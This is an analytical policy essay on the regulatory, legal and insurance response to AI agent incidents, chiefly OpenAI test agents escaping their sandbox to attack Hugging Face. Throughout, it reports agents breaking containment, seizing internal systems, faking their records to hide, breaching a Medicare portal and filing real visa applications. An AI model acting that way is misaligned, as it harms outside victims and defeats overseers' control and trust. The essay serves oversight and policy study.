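The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI notified the office about the Hugging Face breach, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether the company had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

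European officials learned more than California's did through formal reporting. Anthropic was in a similar position, because its Claude model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office then sent formal requests for information about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, and about outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

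*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the European Commission's action an investigation, but in December a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

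The main legal obstacle is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover either company's tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

OpenAI can claim the exemption more easily for its research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model never went on the market, so on a literal reading the Act does not cover it. Sol is a commercial product, and the Commission can more plausibly argue that a company has to assess what a product can do even when running it internally. But the research model drove most of the attack, so a literal reading would exempt the more dangerous of the two. There are good reasons for some exemption, since developers need to test dangerous abilities before release and might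 test less if every experiment could lead to a fine. That argument is weaker once an experiment has reached someone else's computers. OpenAI may also have another defence, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

### Who could demand answers

Several bodies investigated or asked questions, and their powers differed:

| Body | Could it compel answers? | What it did |
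|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | No, they worked by agreement with OpenAI | Spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | It received incident reports, but in its view none was due | Explained its reading of SB 53 to legislators |
| Members of Congress | Not by writing letters | Demanded records, with little success |
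| Fifteen state attorneys general | They could issue subpoenas under their own states' laws | Told OpenAI in August to preserve its evidence |
| Alabama's attorney general | Yes | Issued a subpoena in August |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November |
| European Commission | Yes, from 2 August, if the Act applies | Sent requests for information |

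METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then twice asked them back and gave them more data. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also excluded its response to the incident and its plans for repair.

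OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. But METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. The findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved, but they include little about who at OpenAI ignored which warning.

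Prosecutors can demand the missing documents, and MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes the fifteen states' request for everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards. But prosecutors look for breaches of the law and may never publish what they find, while other developers need to know why the models behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. Such an inquiry needs deep access and could take weeks or months, and neither California nor the EU required one.

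### The lawsuit and the bill

California's suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these allegations.

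The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its monitoring system raised an alert first, on 19 July. Both accounts are partly right, because the alert showed that agents were misbehaving, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm whom they had attacked.

The suit rests on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, so California does not have to prove that SB 53 required a report. It asks for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be

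80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This amount is roughly what METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth. A court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misled customer. But the court orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, have had such incidents, so his complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair. But it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

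None of this clearly pays for Hugging Face's losses. Restitution returns money that OpenAI obtained improperly, which is different from compensating the victim of a hack. The main federal law against hacking doesn't help much either, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break into other systems. A civil claim for negligence would not require proof of intent, but Hugging Face has instead cooperated with OpenAI, and its chief executive publicly thanked the company.

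### A month's delay in Australia

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its part in the attack on the day it found the connection. But when one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

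*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to June and the notice to September. OpenAI therefore seems to have discovered the breach in August, after the Hugging Face attack had made such incidents public. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The two cases may differ because Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch, whereas the Australian government apparently knew nothing until the email came. Google's conduct fits the same pattern. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Three cases are too few to prove that companies disclose faster when someone else already knows, but they are a reason not to assume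 the known incidents are the only ones.

### Would the proposed repairs have helped?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, makes seven recommendations. Two would widen what developers must report, by adding near misses and by covering training, evaluation and internal use. Both would be needed to cover the earlier warnings in the Hugging Face case, because they came before any outside harm and all arose in internal work.

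How much the wider duty would have changed depends on the deadline. This table applies California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours to the three occasions when OpenAI staff noticed something wrong:

| What OpenAI staff noticed | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Agents probing the internal network, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
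| Agents in control of the internal service, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

With a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have arrived before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, whereas a 15-day deadline would have brought in only the report on the events of May by then. The report on the most serious warning would have been due a week after the attack ended.

The regulator would still have had to understand the report and act within days, which is a lot to expect when OpenAI's own responders looked into the activity on 27 June and let the test continue. The duty to report might have done more good inside the company. Someone would have had to decide whether each event was reportable, and a senior manager who had to sign the report might have asked about the message board. That could have addressed the failure OpenAI describes, in which some staff knew about the board but the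 leaders who needed to know did not appreciate its importance.

GovAI also wants developers to plan how to fix failures, and a regulator to check that they carry out the plans and to pass the lessons to other companies. OpenAI made repairs after 5 July. It resumed testing two days later, and the agents got out again by another route the next day. A check of only the repaired flaw would have missed that route. Requiring OpenAI to show that the whole sandbox was secure before restarting could have prevented the attack, if the inspectors could find a flaw that nobody yet knew about. Even if they hadn't found it, the inspection would have delayed the restart.

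Reliable attribution of agents to their developers, another of the recommendations, would have saved less time. If Hugging Face had known whose agents they were when it detected them, it could have called OpenAI perhaps five to seven days sooner. The earlier call would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have stopped the agents before they took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. Attribution would have to work even when agents try to hide, as some of these did by faking their records.

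The other three recommendations affect what investigators learn after an attack. A mandatory independent investigation could have covered May and the reasons testing continued, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow. Rules on which data to preserve would also have helped, since METR's datasets missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. A safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly, might have led OpenAI to disclose more of the 80 incidents sooner. Without that protection, developers have a reason to admit less, because California is using OpenAI's admissions to investigators against it in court.

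None of the seven is a duty to notify the victim directly, which Australia needed most. A 72-hour deadline for telling the Australian government would have cut the wait after discovery by nearly four weeks, but it would not have shortened the time between the breach in June and its discovery.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November, Singer and colleagues (2026) examined how California should implement SB 53. They support an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check that evidence. They want California to build up its evaluation capacity, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort urgent cases from the rest.

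Of these, independent checking could have changed the most in July. OpenAI believed that its sandbox was secure, but an outside team testing it in June might have found a way out. The team would have needed access to internal research systems as well as released models. Triage alone would have achieved nothing, because in the state's view OpenAI had no report to file. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for audits, but companies signed it voluntarily.

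State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Depending on its timing, a yearly audit might easily have missed a message board that appeared in May, though the prospect of an audit could have made OpenAI more careful. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now say that SB 53 should be stronger.

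### The danger of too many reports

A broad reporting duty could produce so many reports that the few important ones are missed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Taken literally, this might include every time an agent tries to access a system and is refused. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and a rule that counted each agent separately would have produced about 700 reports on the Hugging Face attack alone.

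The objection is strong against a duty that wide, but much weaker against one that applies per incident and has a clear trigger. Ten developers with 80 incidents each would send 800 reports, which a small specialist office could read. A law could require an urgent report only when agents reach the internet without permission, take administrator control of a developer's systems or enter someone else's. This trigger would have covered the events of late May and 5 July, but not an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May. It might also have missed the network probing on 27 June, which looked less serious at the time than it was.

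Developers could list the lesser events in the summaries of internal risk that they must already send California every three months. A regulator could then see whether failed escapes were becoming more common without investigating each one. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, and consider both mandatory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting below it. A voluntary channel would be cheap to add, but the Medicare breach suggests that companies may be slow to use it when nobody else has noticed the incident.

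## The White House accord: liability against openness

Eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page safety accord with President Trump. Over the following weeks, his officials asked developers to pay when their models caused harm and to report such harm at once. It is hard to get both, because a developer that reports promptly and fully gives evidence to anyone who wants to make it pay.

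### Four layers and no penalty

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 29 September, the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up for their most advanced models:

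1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

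Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had internal controls, a leading outside auditor and an audit committee, and all three failed together. Congress then made executives personally certify their companies' accounts and created a public body to inspect auditors. The accord has similar layers, but no such law supports them. The developer employs or hires most of the people in these layers, so commercial pressure could make them all fail together.

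Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which both develop models and rent out computing power.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignores it therefore risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but no fine. There may be an indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC might act against a signatory that advertised an independent audit it never had, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor.

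### Who does what in the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also names Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor as leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

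The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The members did not discuss new laws or rules. They and other parts of the government divided the work as follows:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | A working group on the accord |
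| Michael | A system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents |
| The president's science advisers | A report on cybersecurity, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability" |
| The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, and channels for reporting them |

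CISA helped write the guidance but has no seat on the Force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* (Geller, 2026) thought CISA's absence could make it harder for the Force to work with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. The independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre is also in question. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

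### Twenty visa applications

The Force faced its first test before it had met. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

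Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the Force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports, so outside the state and EU reporting duties, the October demand had little more legal force than the accord.

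Officials hoped that existing liability law would supply the missing pressure. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that it would work better than new rules, and Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be. A developer can also blame the customer that deployed the model, because the customer's instructions affect what the model does.

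Even clear liability law would have done little in the visa case, because the State Department suffered no obvious loss for which it could claim damages. But if another Anthropic model later did real damage in the same way, a plaintiff could cite Anthropic's report to show that the company had known of the danger.

Slow detection, as well as fear of liability, can delay reporting. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. Better monitoring might have shortened that part of the delay, but legal protection would not have.

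### Which liability the December memo limits

In mid-November *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software company Emergent, described an apparent reversal. It reported that the Force had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that reported critical incidents, but it dated the meeting to 14 November, two days after it took place. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), describes something narrower. In its account, the Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences", and dealt separately with reporting standards for AI developers. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026)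 stresses that these were discussions and created no new rule or protection.

The White House issued a formal memo on 7 December. As quoted by Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, it tells agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing". Agencies have 12 months to do so, and are expected to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. The relief is meant for reports that no law requires. Its effect on a company that reports would depend on who was pursuing it:

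| What the company faces | Can the memo reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Fines or other action by a federal agency | Yes, where the agency has discretion and changes its policy |
| Claims for damages by customers or victims | Not without a change in the law |
| Suits by states, such as California's against OpenAI | No |
| Responsibility for fixing the flaw | No |

Private suits are largely unaffected, because a president can tell agencies how to use their own powers but cannot abolish other people's legal claims. A law firm similarly wrote on LexBlog that an earlier executive order on cybersecurity offered companies no safe harbour because the executive branch had no authority to indemnify them.

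Congress has that authority and used some of it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share technical information about threats. When they share it with the federal government, they generally have to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security or write to their own regulator, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The law protects companies for monitoring threats and sharing information about them, but not for the security failure itself. A hospital can warn others about an attack without being sued for the warning, but its patients can still sue it over poor security.

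The Act was due to expire on 11 December, four days after the memo. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the Act's protections to 2035. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (The News International, 2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress did not act. The fix would be incomplete because the memo could not replace the Act's protection against private suits.

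The October demand and the December memo conflict less than they seem to. In October the Force was threatening developers whose models had misbehaved, while in December the White House was mainly reassuring organisations that had been attacked. Clayton addressed the memo to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", and the Korean account *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) describes it as covering both individuals and companies. AI developers might therefore qualify.

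They would face two difficulties. First, if the October demand created a real duty to report, their reports are not voluntary and the relief may not apply. Second, the kind of incident matters. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The Hugging Face attack was probably both. The visa applications look like only a control incident, but the quoted parts of the memo concern cybersecurity.

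### Why silence can be cheaper

Suppose an agent damages another firm's systems and only its developer knows. The victim has lost $10 million, and a regulator would fine the developer another $10 million. If the developer reports the incident, it pays $20 million. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone else finds out, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 20 = $4 million. A near miss has no victim, but suppose the regulator would impose the same fine for carelessness. The invented figures below are expected costs in millions of dollars:

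| Rule | Harmful incident, reported | Harmful incident, hidden | Near miss, reported | Near miss, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| No fine for those who report | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, plus a penalty of 40 for hiding an incident | 10 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

Waiving the fine is enough to get the near misses reported, but not the harmful incident, because the victim's claim is still larger than the expected cost of concealing it. The government could cancel that claim too, but then the victim would bear the loss. A penalty of more than $30 million for concealment would make reporting cheaper than concealment and leave the victim's claim intact.

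Another remedy is to make discovery more likely. If outsiders found 60% of hidden incidents, silence about the harmful one would cost 0.6 × $20 million = $12 million on average, and waiving the fine would be enough without any extra penalty.

Protected reporting does not have to make developers careless, either. With no protection, this developer stays silent and expects the harmful incident to cost it $4 million, while under the last rule it reports the incident and pays $10 million. A $6 million safeguard that prevents the incident is therefore worth buying only under the last rule.

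The administration has introduced parts of this arrangement separately. In October it threatened companies that delayed, without naming a penalty, and in December it offered relief to those that report. The threat and the relief would work together only if the threat carried a definite penalty and both applied to the same companies. The example also leaves out that a developer may lose customers' trust by reporting, and that employees may reveal what it hides.

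### What aviation protects

Aviation is the usual model for getting people to admit mistakes. Since 1976 the American space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons and cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

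Accidents and crimes get no such protection. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, and the law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove fault with other evidence. This reduces the conflict between learning from an accident and deciding who pays for it.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national AI incident database, and points to the FAA's tracking of aviation incidents. A database alone would leave out the more important part of that precedent, which is protection for the people who report. Pilots report because NASA, which reads the reports, cannot punish them, and the FAA, which can, has promised not to. In the Super Intelligence Force, Michael is designing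 the reporting system while Ferguson, a fellow leader, runs an enforcement agency. NIST would be closer to NASA's role because it sets standards and does not prosecute.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide. A pilot's report could have come from any of many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have produced a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test. Individual employees might be easier to protect than their employers, and they may know things that senior managers do not.

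Confidential reporting also has a drawback for the public. The 2015 Act exempts threat information that companies share with state and local governments from those governments' freedom of information laws, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. This is sensible for an unrepaired flaw, but if the only report of a break-in were protected, the victim might never learn whose agent was responsible. A reporting law could keep the developer's analysis confidential and still require the developer to tell the victim.

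### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed or hidden. Within two months of signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave some of them more access than an ordinary audit provides. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire).

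| | Audit under the accord | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Whether the company's controls work | Much of what an employee could see | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Who gets the findings | A committee of the board | The company and the public | The company and the public |
| Limits on publication | None of the four layers includes publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

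Publication matters because a board committee shares the company's commercial interests, and regulators, customers and other developers can act only on findings they know about. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify if it keeps a finding from customers until after a product launch.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is too generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away. METR is there by agreement, and has admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations influenced how it drafted the Hugging Face report. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Because METR works at both companies, a weakness in its methods could affect both.

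Even so, evaluators who can look around are more likely to find an unreported incident. That makes staying silent riskier, as in the example above, without any new law. The accord does not require the other four signatories to offer similar access.

### Should the companies police themselves?

Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. One argument for it is that the companies signed less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the White House took almost eighteen months to replace its rules on DNA screening. Developers also know their systems better than legislators do and can change a standard when the technology changes.

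A voluntary standard can also lead to a law. California and the EU now require safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily, and a similar New York law takes effect at the start of 2027. The accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations.

The companies' record is the main argument against relying on them. The Express Tribune notes that developers often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. GovAI observes that official reporting rules did not make these incidents public either, so the record also counts against badly designed regulation. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The accord also does nothing to slow the race.

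A permanent industry body could make self-regulation stronger. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Emergent reports that Clayton thinks more companies may join. American stockbrokers have a much stronger industry body, FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that Clayton used to chair, supervises it. Expulsion is a serious threat because most brokers cannot legally do business with the public without belonging to FINRA, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

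Such a body would also need separate legal protection before its members could jointly decide to hold back dangerous models, which is one of the most useful things it could do. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and the exemption in the 2015 Act covers only the sharing of cybersecurity information.

SB 813, a California bill proposed in 2025, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage if they were certified by private bodies licensed by the state. This incentive could attract companies that a voluntary club does not, and a certifier could demand prompt incident reports in return. But if several certifiers compete for customers, developers may choose the most lenient one, and a certificate that meant little would then make it harder for injured people to win compensation. The state would have to inspect the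 certifiers and withdraw licences from careless ones, so it would still need its own experts.

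## Liability and insurance: a shared insurer for AI developers

An insurer that covers a dangerous model has to pay part of the damage, while a private certifier that approves one keeps its fee and may lose some reputation. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore prefers compulsory liability insurance to certificates that developers buy. In September 2026, three people connected with an AI insurance start-up proposed that the leading developers insure one another. Whether this would make a catastrophe less likely depends first on how much developers stand to lose from one.

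### What developers stand to lose

A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which safeguards those are. Customers also push developers toward safety because they can stop buying a product that harms its users, but they have less reason to stop when the victims are strangers. Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), therefore expects liability to matter most for accidents that hurt outsiders.

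Catastrophes weaken this incentive. Suppose that a developer with $50 billion to lose could take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution is worth the fall in probability times the amount at stake:

- For society, 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year.
- For the developer, 0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million a year.

If the precaution costs $100 million a year, society gets back five times that amount, but the developer loses $75 million a year by taking it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because courts cannot collect more than the company owns.

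The $25 million figure is also correct only if victims always win. If they could prove only half the time that this developer's model caused the harm, the precaution would be worth $12.5 million to the developer. Proof is harder when several companies' products were involved or when the injury appears late. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. After the worst catastrophes, there might be nobody left to sue or no courts to hear the case.

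In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed when a society should rely on liability and when it should rely on safety rules. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, while rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Both conditions apply to advanced AI, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, but the worst harms would exceed their assets and might be hard to trace. Shavell recommends using both in such cases. A rule sets a minimum that even a company with little to lose must meet, and liability gives a company that knows of further dangers a reason to do more. A regulator that knew about the $100 million precaution could require it, regardless of what it was worth to the developer.

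Insurance can strengthen liability by turning a possible future loss into a yearly bill, which falls if the company can show that it has become safer. Insurance usually has to be compulsory, because a company has no reason to insure against a loss that nobody could make it pay. Trout cites several studies of environmental damage in which companies that could escape liability through bankruptcy took less care. In one of them, the economist Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement for oil and gas drillers improved environmental outcomes.

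### The market for AI cover

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI instead. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Allen mainly worries that businesses will adopt AI more slowly. The withdrawal may also slow the wrong companies, because a hospital that cannot insure an AI product may decide not to use it, while a developer with billions of dollars can continue without insurance.

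A few start-ups and large insurers such as Munich Re sell AI cover, but when Trout surveyed the market in 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents with AI products, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Ordinary business policies also almost always exclude acts of war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a company could not insure against an AI agent shutting down a power grid.

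AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much as its possible lawsuits might require, and that some AI companies were considering setting aside investors' money instead. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned in its share-offering prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity. The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had promised some uncapped indemnities (payments for other people's losses).

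Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is no evidence that such an incident is likely. But its description of the insurance market is consistent with Trout's estimate that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, and the harm in the example would use up nearly all of it.

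Even the full $20 billion would change the developer's calculation only slightly. Added to the developer's own $50 billion, it would raise the yearly value of the precaution from $25 million to $35 million, provided the insurer noticed the precaution and lowered its price to match.

### An insurer owned by its customers

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe one that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, a crowded city of wooden houses where fires spread easily. It paid for fire damage, encouraged people to build in brick, and helped improve firefighting equipment.

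In their September 2026 proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue that existing liability law is not enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers. Such a settlement may compensate the victim without any expert finding out what went wrong. They want the leading developers to form a mutual insurer, which would pool their losses and have three further tasks.

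The first is to enforce safety standards. An insurer can raise the premium of a member that falls short, or refuse to cover it. If the law required cover, a developer that lost it would have to stop the insured activity.

Members would also review each other's incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, METR could examine only the period and subjects that OpenAI allowed. A mutual insurer could make wider access a condition of coverage, and its reviewers could include engineers from rival companies who have run similar tests.

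Finally, the mutual would pay for joint safety research. A developer that invents a better safeguard bears the whole cost, but its competitors can often copy the result, so each developer has reason to spend too little. The mutual would charge all its members for the research and share the results with them.

Pooling losses weakens each member's incentive to take precautions, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Suppose six developers share every loss equally, and a precaution would cut one member's yearly chance of a $12 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.005 × $12 billion = $60 million a year. An uninsured developer that could afford the loss would gain all $60 million, but a member of the mutual would gain only $10 million, with the other $50 million going to the other five members. If the precaution costs $30 million, the uninsured developer would take it, but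 the member wouldn't unless the mutual insisted. Inspections and standards must make up for this weaker incentive before the mutual makes anyone safer than they were without insurance.

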